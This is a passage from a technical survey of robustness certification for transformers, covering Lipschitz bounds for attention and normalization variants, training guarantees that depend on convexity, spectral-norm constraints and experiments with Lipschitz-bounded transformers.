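| Global bound, ε = 0.00001 | 316 | 2,702 |
| Global bound, ε = 0.000001 | 1,000 | 2,702 |
| Global bound, ε = 0 | no finite bound | 2,702 |
| All tokens provably have a standard deviation of at least 1 | 1 | 2,702 |
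| ε = 0.00001 and smaller query and key weights, with ‖A‖₂ = 0.01 | 316 | 229 |
| Centring only, tokens provably no longer than 100 | 1.001 | 35,014 |
| Centring only, no limit on token length | 1.001 | no finite bound |

At ordinary widths and sequence lengths, attention contributes a larger factor to the bound than normalization does. Its factor overtakes normalization's at three tokens when ε = 0.00001 and at 27 when ε = 0.000001. Normalization contributes the larger factor if the sequence is very short, if the query and key weights are small, or if ε is close to zero. A lower limit on the tokens' spread makes normalization's factor small but leaves attention's unchanged, since the normalized tokens are still about √d long.

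Removing the division, as CenterNorm does, avoids normalization's large constant but also removes the limit on R, so the branch has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. In the example, centring alone still gives a smaller bound than layer normalization with ε = 0.00001 whenever we can prove that the tokens entering attention have length at most about 490. We have to prove this for each block, and the possible length of the tokens may grow with depth.

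RMSNorm involves the same choice. Castin and colleagues note that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to scaling every token to length 1 and then applying attention with rescaled weights, so the attention bound applies with R = 1. This bound covers only the attention step, and the scaling itself has a finite bound only if ε is positive.

A 1-Lipschitz cap on token length, like the one in Sakai and Imaizumi's simplified transformer, avoids the conflict, but it makes tokens longer than the cap identical if they differ only in length. With a cap of 1, the attention factor in the example is 14 × 1.25 = 17.5.

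### Scores based on squared distance

Another approach is to change the scores so that attention has a global bound without any limit on its inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, in a design called *L2 attention*. The score between tokens i and j is

−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √dₕ,

where qᵢ is the query of token i and kⱼ is the key of token j. The design also requires W_Q = W_K, so every token's query equals its own key. Its distance to itself is then zero, the smallest possible, and a distant token gets an exponentially small weight.

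In the three-token example, the middle token's scores become −s², 0 and −s². The derivative of its output is

(1 + 4s²e^(−s²)) / (1 + 2e^(−s²)).

This is almost exactly 1 at s = 10 and does not exceed about 1.65 for any s. The distant values are still large, but the exponential reduces their weights faster than s² grows.

The argument fails if the query and key weights differ. Suppose the query weight is 1, the key weight is −1, and the tokens are s, −2s and 0. The first token's query is s, and the three keys are −s, 2s and 0. The query is equally close to the second and third keys and further from the first, so for large s the first token divides its attention almost equally between two values that are 2s apart. The derivative of its output with respect to its input is then about −2s², which is again unbounded.

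L2 attention also multiplies the averaged tokens by W_Q W_Qᵀ/√dₕ before applying W_V. Without this step, the tokens could be far apart in directions that W_Q ignores, and their distances would not reduce the weights. For one head, the Euclidean bound is

L = √n · (4c + 1) · ‖W_Q‖₂² · ‖W_V‖₂ · ‖W_O‖₂ / √dₕ,

where c is the solution of c·e^(c+1) = n − 1 and grows more slowly than log n. The formula printed by Kim and colleagues has ‖W_Q‖₂ instead of its square, which is too small when this norm exceeds 1. With a single token, for example, attention reduces to a fixed linear map whose norm can be as large as ‖W_Q‖₂² · ‖W_V‖₂ · ‖W_O‖₂ / √dₕ.

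For 196 tokens, queries with 64 entries and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for L2 attention is about 24, compared with 2,702 for dot-product attention after normalization. Part of this difference comes from the extra matrix, which makes the outputs at least eight times smaller. Without that reduction, the bound would be about 189. The L2 bound holds for every input, so a designer can combine L2 attention with CenterNorm and keep a finite global bound, but it still grows with sequence length.

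Kim and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one character at a time to measure how much performance L2 attention loses. Replacing the dot product with a distance made almost no difference, and setting W_Q = W_K reduced performance slightly. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound reduced it more. With two layers, the test loss was 1.06 for dot-product attention, 1.17 for L2 attention and 1.25 for the version divided by its bound.

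Greater depth made up most of the difference. At a fixed learning rate, dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18. The best losses at any depth were 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for undivided L2 and 1.029 for divided L2. The divided version used a bound for changes measured by their largest single entry, which is tighter than the Euclidean bound, so these results don't show how much a Euclidean guarantee would raise the loss.

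### Scores based on cosine similarity

*Scaled cosine attention* compares only the directions of queries and keys. It first divides each query by its length, using q̂ = q/√(‖q‖² + ε), and does the same for each key. The score between tokens i and j is then

τ · q̂ᵢ · k̂ⱼ,

where τ is a positive scale that the designer chooses or the network learns. Every score lies between −τ and τ.

Limiting the scores doesn't give a global bound if the values can still be large. With identity weight matrices and the tokens (1, 0), (0, s) and (0, −s), moving the first token slightly towards (0, s) changes its attention weights at a rate that hardly depends on s. But those weights multiply values of length s, so the derivative grows without limit as s increases. A global bound therefore requires dividing the values by their lengths too, which we assume below.

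Dividing a vector by √(‖q‖² + ε) has Lipschitz constant 1/√ε. Adding up the effects of the values, queries and keys as before gives, for one head,

L = (√n · ‖W_V‖₂ + τ‖W_Q‖₂ + τ√n · ‖W_K‖₂) / √ε.

The bound no longer depends on the token length R, but the factor 1/√ε from layer normalization appears again. In the three-token example, the middle token's derivative is about (1 + 2τ)/(3√ε) for large s. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is 316, which is larger than the derivative for dot-product attention at s = 10. Unlike the dot-product derivative, it stays at 316 when s is 100 or 1,000.

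Increasing ε lowers the bound but weakens the scores and values of short vectors. Reducing τ also lowers it, but limits how far a token can concentrate its attention. With 196 tokens and τ = 1, a token can put at most 3.7% of its weight on any one key. With τ = 10, it can put 99% on one key even if all the other keys are at right angles to its query. For τ = 10 and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is 164/√ε, which is about 52,000 at ε = 0.00001 and 164 at ε = 1. Cosine attention also discards the lengths of the queries, keys and values, except where they are small enough for ε to matter, so the network can't use a longer query to concentrate attention more strongly.

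## Convex losses, non-convex training and what each guarantee depends on

Some guarantees in machine learning hold only if training has found the best possible weights, and their proofs usually require a convex loss. Training a transformer, like training any ordinary network with hidden layers, is a non-convex problem. The spectral-norm certificate is still valid, since it concerns only the finished network. But because training is non-convex, nobody can be sure it will produce a network with large certified radii.

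### Two meanings of "convex loss"

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A loss can be convex in the network's output scores or in its weights, and these two properties are easy to confuse.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the scores. If y is the correct class and F₁, …, F_C are the scores, it equals

log(e^F₁ + … + e^F_C) − F_y.

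The hinge loss is zero if the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least a chosen amount c, and otherwise equals the shortfall. It is also convex in the scores. Both losses depend on the network only through its scores, so they are convex in the scores for a transformer as well as for a linear classifier.

Convexity in the weights is a much stronger condition than convexity in the scores. A linear model satisfies it because its scores Wx are linear in W, but a hidden layer breaks it because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, f(x) = a · ReLU(wx), where a negative score favours class B, and is trained on the single input x = 1 with correct class B. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^f), which is convex in f. The weights (w, a) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give f = 0 and a loss of 0.69. At their midpoint,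 (1, 1), the score is 1 and the loss is 1.31, so the loss is not convex in the weights, because a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

The second derivatives show where convexity is lost. With respect to the weights, they form the matrix

JᵀHJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂Fⱼ) · ∇²Fⱼ,

where ℓ is the loss, J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights, H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and ∇²Fⱼ contains those of score j with respect to the weights. If the loss is convex in the scores, JᵀHJ has no negative eigenvalues. The sum contains the network's own curvature and can have either sign. In the example, at (1, 1) and along the direction (1, −1), JᵀHJ contributes 0 and the sum contributes −1.46, so the loss curves downwards. Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, derive both parts for a transformer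 block, including layer normalization and the feedforward part. They use squared loss, but the same split applies to cross-entropy.

### From a change in scores to a change in loss

Cross-entropy and hinge loss are also Lipschitz in the scores, with constant √2. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and its length never exceeds √2. If the network has Lipschitz bound L, then

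|loss(x′) − loss(x)| ≤ √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖.

For L = 1, an input change of length 0.5 can raise the loss by at most 0.71. This bound doesn't require convexity. Convexity adds a lower bound, since the loss after a change in the scores is at least the linear estimate from its gradient at the original scores. Convexity also helps verifiers that can enclose all reachable scores in a polytope, because the highest loss in the polytope occurs at a corner.

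An upper bound on the loss can certify a prediction, but for a smaller radius than the margin does. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half and is therefore the predicted class. Scores of 4.1, 2.7 and 0.3 give a cross-entropy of 0.24 if the top class is correct. With L = 1, the loss stays below 0.69 for input changes up to 0.32, whereas the margin of 1.4 certifies a radius of 0.99.

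### The certificate of a finished network

The four premises of the feedforward proof concern the network's layers, connections and weights, not its training. The same weights therefore give the same certified radii, whether someone found them by solving an optimization problem exactly or typed them in by chance. Accordingly, Brau and colleagues define certifiability as something a program establishes by computation on the deployed model.

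The certificate therefore remains valid even if training stopped early, reached a poor local minimum or used mislabelled data, although the certified prediction may then be wrong. Further training changes the weights, so premise 4 requires a new calculation.

### Guarantees that do depend on training

Other guarantees compare the trained model with the model that different training data would have produced, or with the best possible model. These guarantees can fail if training doesn't reach the optimum.

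One example is a limit on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds false examples to the training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a defender who discards outliers and then trains a model with a convex loss on the remaining examples. They assume that the dataset is large enough for the loss on clean training data to approximate the test loss, and that discarding outliers from the clean data has little effect. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on clean and poisoned data together is at least the loss on the clean data. The trained model minimizes this total, so no other model θ can have a lower total. The trained model's average loss is therefore at most

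U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + (poisoned share) · (worst loss of θ on any example that passes the filter),

where the poisoned share is the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones.

The proof requires the trained model to be a global minimizer. If training a deep network stops at a worse local minimum, U(θ) no longer bounds its loss. If the loss is convex in the weights, training can reach the global minimum in practice. An algorithm can then also minimize U(θ) and construct an attack that nearly matches the bound when the dataset is large.

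Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear classifiers with an idealised filter that uses the true centre of each class. With poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified a test error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. On film reviews, however, adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. When the filter instead used class centres estimated from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poisoned data raised the error on the digits to 40%.

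Another example is *certified removal*, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, propose for people who ask a company to delete their data. The aim is to update a trained model so that it is statistically hard to distinguish from one trained without the deleted example. For a linear classifier trained on n examples with the penalty (λn/2)‖w‖², they replace the trained weights w* with

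w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining examples, and Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. This is one step of Newton's method towards the new minimum.

Convexity and the penalty ensure that every eigenvalue of H is at least λ(n − 1), so H is invertible and the step is short. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the gradient that remains after the step has length at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), which is 0.01 for 10,001 examples and λ = 0.1. The remaining gradient could still reveal something about the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training. That part of the proof requires the loss to have exactly one minimizer for each random term.

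A non-convex loss may give H zero or negative eigenvalues, in which case the Newton step may not exist or may lead away from a minimum. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* that the minimizer isn't unique either, because many weight vectors give the same function, for instance when the hidden neurons are reordered. They prove that the functions represented by the best-fitting weights still converge as the data grow, including for transformers. For their practical training algorithm, they prove only that the gradient is zero at any limit it approaches. Later work on removal also uses convex models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies logistic regression with a squared penalty and finds that a second Newton step makes the updated weights much more accurate. Retraining a non-convex model from scratch without the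 deleted example still removes it completely, but takes far more computation.

Guarantees that training has reached the optimum use convexity most directly. If a loss is convex in the weights, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. In a non-convex problem, it may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer-Monteiro Factorization*, nevertheless derive a check for some two-layer networks by relating them to a convex problem. Let λ be the strength of the penalty on the weights and g the size, in a suitable norm, of the gradient of the unpenalized loss in the convex problem. At any point where training has stopped with zero overall gradient, the training objective exceeds its minimum by at most a fraction

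max(0, g/λ − 1).

With λ = 0.1 and g = 0.12, the solution is within 20% of the optimum. The proof uses the fact that a convex loss never falls below its tangent plane, so the gradient at one solution limits how much better any other solution can be. In a test on 150 points arranged in three spirals, gradient descent almost never found the global minimum, even though the network had only two layers.

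### Convex versions of two-layer networks and attention

Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a convex problem, if the network has enough neurons and training penalizes the squared weights. Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, explain the result for networks with a single output,

f(x) = α₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + αₘ ReLU(wₘ · x).

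The reformulation removes two sources of non-convexity:

- A neuron switches on and off as its weights change, but a finite training set allows only finitely many on–off patterns. For the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), a neuron without a bias can be on for all three, for only the first two, for only the third, or for none. Within each pattern its output is linear in wⱼ, so the convex problem uses separate variables for each pattern.
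- The network multiplies wⱼ by αⱼ. Scaling wⱼ up and αⱼ down by the same factor doesn't change the function, but the penalty (λ/2)(‖wⱼ‖² + αⱼ²) is smallest when ‖wⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|. It then equals λ‖wⱼ‖|αⱼ|. A single vector uⱼ = |αⱼ|wⱼ with penalty λ‖uⱼ‖ can therefore replace both, with separate vectors for positive and negative αⱼ.

In the one-neuron example, this means replacing the product aw with a single number u. The loss becomes log(1 + e^u), which is convex in u.

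The sum of the lengths ‖uⱼ‖ in the penalty is also a valid Lipschitz bound for the network. When ‖wⱼ‖ = |αⱼ| for every neuron, the product bound used in the certificate is never larger than this sum. For this small class of networks, solving the convex problem therefore gives the best trade-off between the training loss and a Lipschitz bound.

The difficulty is the number of patterns, which for n training inputs that span r dimensions can be as large as 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, or about 4 × 10²⁵ for 1,000 inputs in ten dimensions. Sampling patterns at random makes the problem smaller but gives an approximate solution. Zeger and Pilanci report that for ordinary networks with more layers, the same technique gives a convex problem whose optimum differs from that of the original, even if the activations are linear. The technique works for deeper networks that consist of many separate networks in parallel,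 with their outputs summed.

A 2022 paper by Sahiner and others extended the approach to attention. As Sahiner and colleagues restate the result, each head computes

σ(X A Xᵀ) X B,

where A takes the place of the query and key matrices, B takes the place of the value and output matrices, and σ is linear, ReLU or a variant of ReLU instead of softmax. In the linear case, the output depends only on products of an entry of A with an entry of B, added up over the heads, and the training loss is convex in these sums. Ordinary training then has no local minima that aren't also global, as long as there are enough heads. For tokens with d entries and c outputs, d² + dc heads are always enough. With d = 768 and c = 10, that is about 600,000 heads, while transformers of this width typically have 12 per block.

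The model is also only a single attention operation, without layer normalization, residual connections or a feedforward part. Sahiner and colleagues build deeper convolutional networks by training two-layer networks one after another, freezing each before starting the next. With five stages, they reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary six-layer network that other researchers trained end to end. However, any guarantee of optimality applies to each stage separately, not to the whole network.

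Convex training doesn't provide a robustness certificate either. Doubling X multiplies the output of a linear attention head by eight, so the head has no global Lipschitz constant even though we can find its optimal weights.

### What non-convex training costs the certificate

For a linear classifier with a convex loss and a penalty on the weights, training finds the objective's best trade-off between large margins and small norms. In a deep network, training may not find weights that achieve both, even if they exist.

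For example, Hu and colleagues' plain convolutional networks failed to train at 18 blocks, even though they include LiResNet as a special case and so suitable weights exist. We therefore can't tell from a low certified robust accuracy whether the architecture or the optimization is at fault. The amount of data also matters. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

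### Three ways to keep the norms small

Designers can limit the spectral norms by adding a penalty to the loss, changing how the network computes its weights, or modifying the optimizer's update.

Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, use a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. The penalty is zero when W is *orthogonal*, meaning all its singular values equal 1. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But there is time for only a few such steps after each training update, and updates on the classification loss keep moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the norms end up close to 1 but aren't guaranteed to be. If 24 layers each have norm 1.05, their product is 3.2, and a certifier that assumed a bound of 1 would report radii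 3.2 times too large, so the certificate is valid only if the certifier measures the final norms.

*Parameterization* trains a free matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula whose result always has spectral norm at most 1. One example is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix it is a rotation, and training changes only the angle. The convex potential layer and SLL also work this way, although their formulas include the activation. The program has to evaluate the formula throughout training, but for most of these methods it can store the resulting weights afterwards.

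The limit is exact only if the program evaluates the formula accurately. *Spectral normalization* divides θ by its spectral norm, usually estimated by power iteration. In the earlier example, dividing diag(3, 0.5) by the first estimate, 2.15, leaves a norm of 1.4. *Almost-orthogonal layers* avoid the iteration by dividing each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding column of θᵀθ. The Gershgorin theorem then guarantees a norm of at most 1.

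*Manifold optimization* starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the update so that they stay orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would break this property. The optimizer therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices. A straight step in that direction still leaves the surface slightly. For a 2×2 rotation, a step of size 0.1 multiplies the norm by about 1.005, and 1,000 such steps would multiply it by about 145. The optimizer instead follows the curve of the surface with

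W ← W exp(−ηA),

where η is the step size and A is the antisymmetric part of Wᵀ times the gradient, (Wᵀ∇ℓ − ∇ℓᵀW)/2. The exponential is orthogonal, so the new W is too.

In exact arithmetic, parameterization and manifold optimization thus enforce the bound exactly, while a penalty doesn't. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold method that works directly on convolution kernels, and LipNeXt replaces ordinary convolutions for this reason. Transformers don't have this problem because their linear maps are plain matrices. The choice of optimizer, such as Muon or AdamW, can also affect how well training works under norm constraints.

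### Margin losses

Networks with small norms still need a loss that produces large margins. Certifying a radius r requires the correct class to lead by more than √2 · L · r, and training can target this lead directly by setting c = √2 · L · r in the hinge loss.

A smoother alternative subtracts the target from the correct class's score, divides the scores by a *temperature* t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. The table compares these losses for two classes, L = 1 and a target radius of 0.5, which requires a margin of 0.71. A negative margin means the wrong class has the higher score.

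| Margin of the correct class | Certified radius | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy with offset, t = 1 | Cross-entropy with offset, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | wrong prediction | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 3.0 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Once an example's margin reaches the target, it adds nothing to the hinge loss and almost nothing to the cross-entropy at low temperature. At t = 1, larger margins still reduce the cross-entropy noticeably. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy more.

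GloRo, Leino and colleagues' method, whose certifier Tobler and colleagues tested, adds an extra class for "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · r, so the network certifies an input at radius r exactly when the extra class doesn't win. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one. Because L depends on the current weights, this loss encourages both larger margins and smaller norms. EMMA, the loss Hu and colleagues used for LiResNet, extends this idea by adjusting the required lead for each rival class and example. A more recent loss, *logit annealing*, reduces the reward for examples whose margins are already well above the target, so that training concentrates on the others.

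## Transformers built from Lipschitz parts

Each repair in the earlier sections fixes one part of the transformer block. Applying all of them gives the whole network a finite Lipschitz bound, and researchers have trained several such transformers. Keeping that bound small throughout training without losing accuracy is much harder. In the largest experiment so far, which trained models with 145 million parameters, some models had a small bound and others had competitive accuracy, but none had both.

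### LipsFormer

In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) aim to make training more stable, not to certify predictions. Transformers often become unstable early in training, so engineers usually start with a very small learning rate and raise it gradually, which is called warmup. Qi and colleagues trace the instability to the parts of the transformer block that have no finite Lipschitz constant.

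Qi and colleagues built LipsFormer by modifying two vision transformers, Swin and CSwin. It uses CenterNorm, cosine attention and the weighted residual connection x + α ⊙ f(x), where α is a learned vector that starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2. They also divide each randomly drawn weight matrix by its spectral norm before training, so every linear map starts out 1-Lipschitz. In attention, they divide the concatenated outputs of p heads by p. They describe this as a heuristic, but it more than offsets any increase in the Lipschitz constant from concatenation. Luo and colleagues prove that the squared constant of concatenated functions is at most the sum of their squared constants, so p heads, each with constant L, have a joint constant of at most √p · L.

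For a network with M residual branches and α = 1/M, Qi and colleagues prove that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch. Each branch multiplies the bound by at most 1 + κ/M, and (1 + κ/M)^M never exceeds e^κ. If every branch is 1-Lipschitz, the bound is about 2.7 at any depth.

The attention branch is far from 1-Lipschitz, however. For one head and n tokens, their bound is

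(2n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖₂ + 2(n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖₂ + 2n‖W_V‖₂) / √ε.

With 128 tokens, τ = 12, ε = 0.000001 and weight matrices of norm 1, κ is about 390 million, and e^κ has about 170 million digits. The tighter bound for cosine attention from the section on self-attention grows with √n instead of n² and gives about 159,000 in the same case, which is still far too large for a certificate.

LipsFormer works well as a training method. On ImageNet, its three CSwin-based models reached 83.5%, 83.8% and 84.6% accuracy without warmup, compared with 82.7%, 83.6% and 84.2% for the original CSwin models. Some of the gain may come from convolutions that Qi and colleagues added to each block, since removing them from the smallest model lowered its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a shorter training run. In the same series of runs, training failed when they restored layer normalization or dot-product attention,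 or when α started at 0.4.

The Lipschitz guarantee applies only at the start of training, because the weight matrices, the scales in CenterNorm and α can all grow afterwards. Qi and colleagues point out that one could confine the scales and α to fixed ranges, but they left this constraint out because they needed stability mainly in the early steps. Their experiments also used a larger α than the theorem assumes. The smallest CSwin-based model has 25 blocks, each with convolution, attention and feedforward parts. If we count these as 75 branches and take each as 1-Lipschitz, α = 0.2 gives a bound of about 870,000, compared with 2.7 with the theorem's α.

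### A norm for changes to the weights

Choosing a learning rate requires knowing how much a network's output changes when its weights change, as well as when its input changes. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider both together in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*. They wanted to let engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider or deeper one.

They measure vectors by the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. This *RMS norm* is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. The matching norm for a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase the RMS norm of a vector. This equals

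‖W‖₂ · √(d_in/d_out),

where d_in and d_out are the sizes of the layer's input and output. In the rest of this section, ‖W‖ without a subscript stands for this rescaled spectral norm.

Large and colleagues build a network out of *modules*, which may be single layers or larger parts. Each module has a *sensitivity* s and a norm for changes to its weights. They call a module *well-normed* if, for small changes,

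- changing the input by Δx moves the output by at most s · ‖Δx‖, and
- changing the weights by Δw moves the output by at most ‖Δw‖ in the module's norm.

A linear layer with s = 1 meets the first condition if ‖W‖ is at most 1. It meets the second if its inputs have RMS norm at most 1, because changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by ΔW · x, whose norm is then at most ‖ΔW‖.

Simple rules combine modules into a network. When one module feeds another, their sensitivities multiply, as in the product bound. Any movement that a weight change causes in the first module also passes through the second, so it grows by up to the second module's sensitivity s₂. For two modules with equal shares of the learning, the combined norm is

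max(2 · s₂ · ‖Δw₁‖, 2 · ‖Δw₂‖).

With s₂ = 1, ‖Δw₁‖ = 0.01 and ‖Δw₂‖ = 0.03, the output moves by at most 0.04 to first order, and the modular norm gives a looser bound of 0.06. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound on weight changes in ReLU networks also uses the fact that later layers amplify an error made in an earlier one.

Applying these rules to the whole network gives the *modular norm*. Dividing each weight update by its modular norm made the best learning rate roughly the same across widths and depths, for both small GPT models and image networks. For residual networks, Large and colleagues use the weighted average from the section on residual connections, with α = 1/M, and prove a bound on the network's second derivatives that doesn't grow with depth.

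These guarantees need well-normed modules, and Large and colleagues ensured this only at initialization. They suggest enforcing it during training as future work.

### Bounding the activations, then the Lipschitz constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues took up that suggestion in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They remove layer normalization, average the residual connections as Large and colleagues do, and divide GELU by its largest slope, 1.1289. They also limit the RMS norm of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input, to at most 1.

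Attention keeps the dot product but divides it by dₕ instead of √dₕ. If queries and keys have RMS norm at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz bound still depends on the size of the tokens, so the algorithm first computes how large they can become. It measures a sequence's size by the largest RMS norm among its tokens.

The first pass tracks an upper bound R on the tokens' norm, starting from R = 1 at the embeddings. An attention branch averages the values, so its output norm is at most ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖ · R. A feedforward branch's output norm is at most ‖W_up‖ · ‖W_down‖ · R/1.1289. After each branch, the program updates R to a weighted average of R and the branch's bound, using the same weights that the residual connection gives x and f(x).

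The second pass multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of the averaged residual connections. Each bound is (1 − α) + α · L_f, where L_f is the branch's Lipschitz constant and α is its weight.

For a feedforward branch, L_f is ‖W_up‖ · ‖W_down‖. Newhouse and colleagues mistakenly divide this product by 1.1289, although they have already divided the activation by 1.1289 to make it 1-Lipschitz. Over 12 blocks, the extra division makes the resulting bound too small by a factor of at most about 4.

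For attention, they prove that changes Δq, Δk and Δv in the queries, keys and values move the output by at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

As in the earlier attention bounds, the proof adds up the effects of the values, queries and keys. Each of the three can change by as much as the token does, so the architecture multiplies the attention output by 1/3, which makes the branch 1-Lipschitz if all the norms are at most 1.

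The √n factor from the earlier attention bounds doesn't appear here. If moving one token shifts every output by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the total change grows with √n, but the largest change in any one token does not.

### Muon and the spectral soft cap

The algorithm gives a small bound only if the weight norms stay small, and each training step can increase them. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, nobody knows in advance how large the spectral norm of an update will be. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate η.

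With Muon, even ordinary weight decay enforces a limit. Each step first shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη, where λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds at most η to their norm. A norm of 1/λ stays where it is, since

(1/λ)(1 − λη) + η = 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, a weight matrix that starts with norm at most 10 therefore never exceeds 10.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, although only the largest ones threaten the limit. Newhouse and colleagues designed the *spectral soft cap* to act mainly on those. It applies two polynomials to every singular value x, one after the other:

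p₁(x) = x − αx³ and p₂(x) = x + αx³.

Here α sets the strength of the cap and is unrelated to the residual weight. A program can apply p₁ without computing the singular values, because W − αWWᵀW has singular value p₁(x) for each singular value x of W. The two steps nearly cancel for small x, but for large x the first subtracts more than the second adds back.

Their theorem states that some smallest α keeps the norm at or below a chosen cap σ_max after every Muon step. A step with weight decay can raise the norm from σ_max to at most k = σ_max(1 − λη) + η. Setting p₂(p₁(k)) equal to σ_max gives an equation of degree four for α:

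k − 3k⁵α² + 3k⁷α³ − k⁹α⁴ = σ_max.

If one step can't raise the norm more than about 30% above the cap, the combined polynomial is increasing up to k, so the smaller singular values also end up below σ_max.

If the cap is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no weight decay, then k = 1.1 and α is about 0.159. The table shows what happens to three singular values after a step, compared with spectral normalization, which shrinks all three by the same factor.

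| Singular value after the step | Spectral soft cap | Spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.455 |

Newhouse and colleagues also test a *spectral hard cap*, which approximates min(x, σ_max) more closely but can accumulate errors late in training. For AdamW they propose the *spectral hammer*, which resets only the largest singular value to σ_max at each step. The hammer doesn't guarantee that the spectral norm stays within σ_max, because several singular values may grow past the cap in one step.

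### Muon against AdamW

They compared the optimizers in about 2,400 training runs, with 1,600 small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 three-block, character-level transformers trained on the works of Shakespeare. For each combination of optimizer and constraint, they varied the learning rate and the strength of the constraint, then plotted the lowest validation loss in each range of Lipschitz bounds.

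With either weight decay or spectral normalization, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, on both images and text. The spectral hammer was the only method that made AdamW competitive. In a comparison of seven constraint methods under Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of plain weight decay's accuracy.

The result is more convincing because it holds on two quite different tasks, but the comparison between Muon and AdamW is not entirely even. The CIFAR-10 experiments covered 928 settings for Muon and 682 for AdamW, and most of the capped AdamW runs used lower caps than the Muon runs did. The results also come only from small networks.

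They tested adversarial robustness only on the CIFAR-10 MLPs, not on any transformer. Two networks both had about 45% accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network's accuracy fell much more slowly as the attacks grew stronger.

These bounds use RMS norms. With 3,072 input values and 10 scores, they correspond to Euclidean bounds of 0.87 and 435. An image with margin 1 would have a certified radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second.

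### Results on text

A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a well-known public baseline that was larger and trained for longer. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be carefully tuned. Their best loss was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text, starting from the *NanoGPT speedrun*, a competition to reach a fixed loss in the shortest time. Accuracy is again the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last two models in the table trained on more data than the others or used different parts, as explained below.

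| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap 8, spectral hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Cap 8, spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

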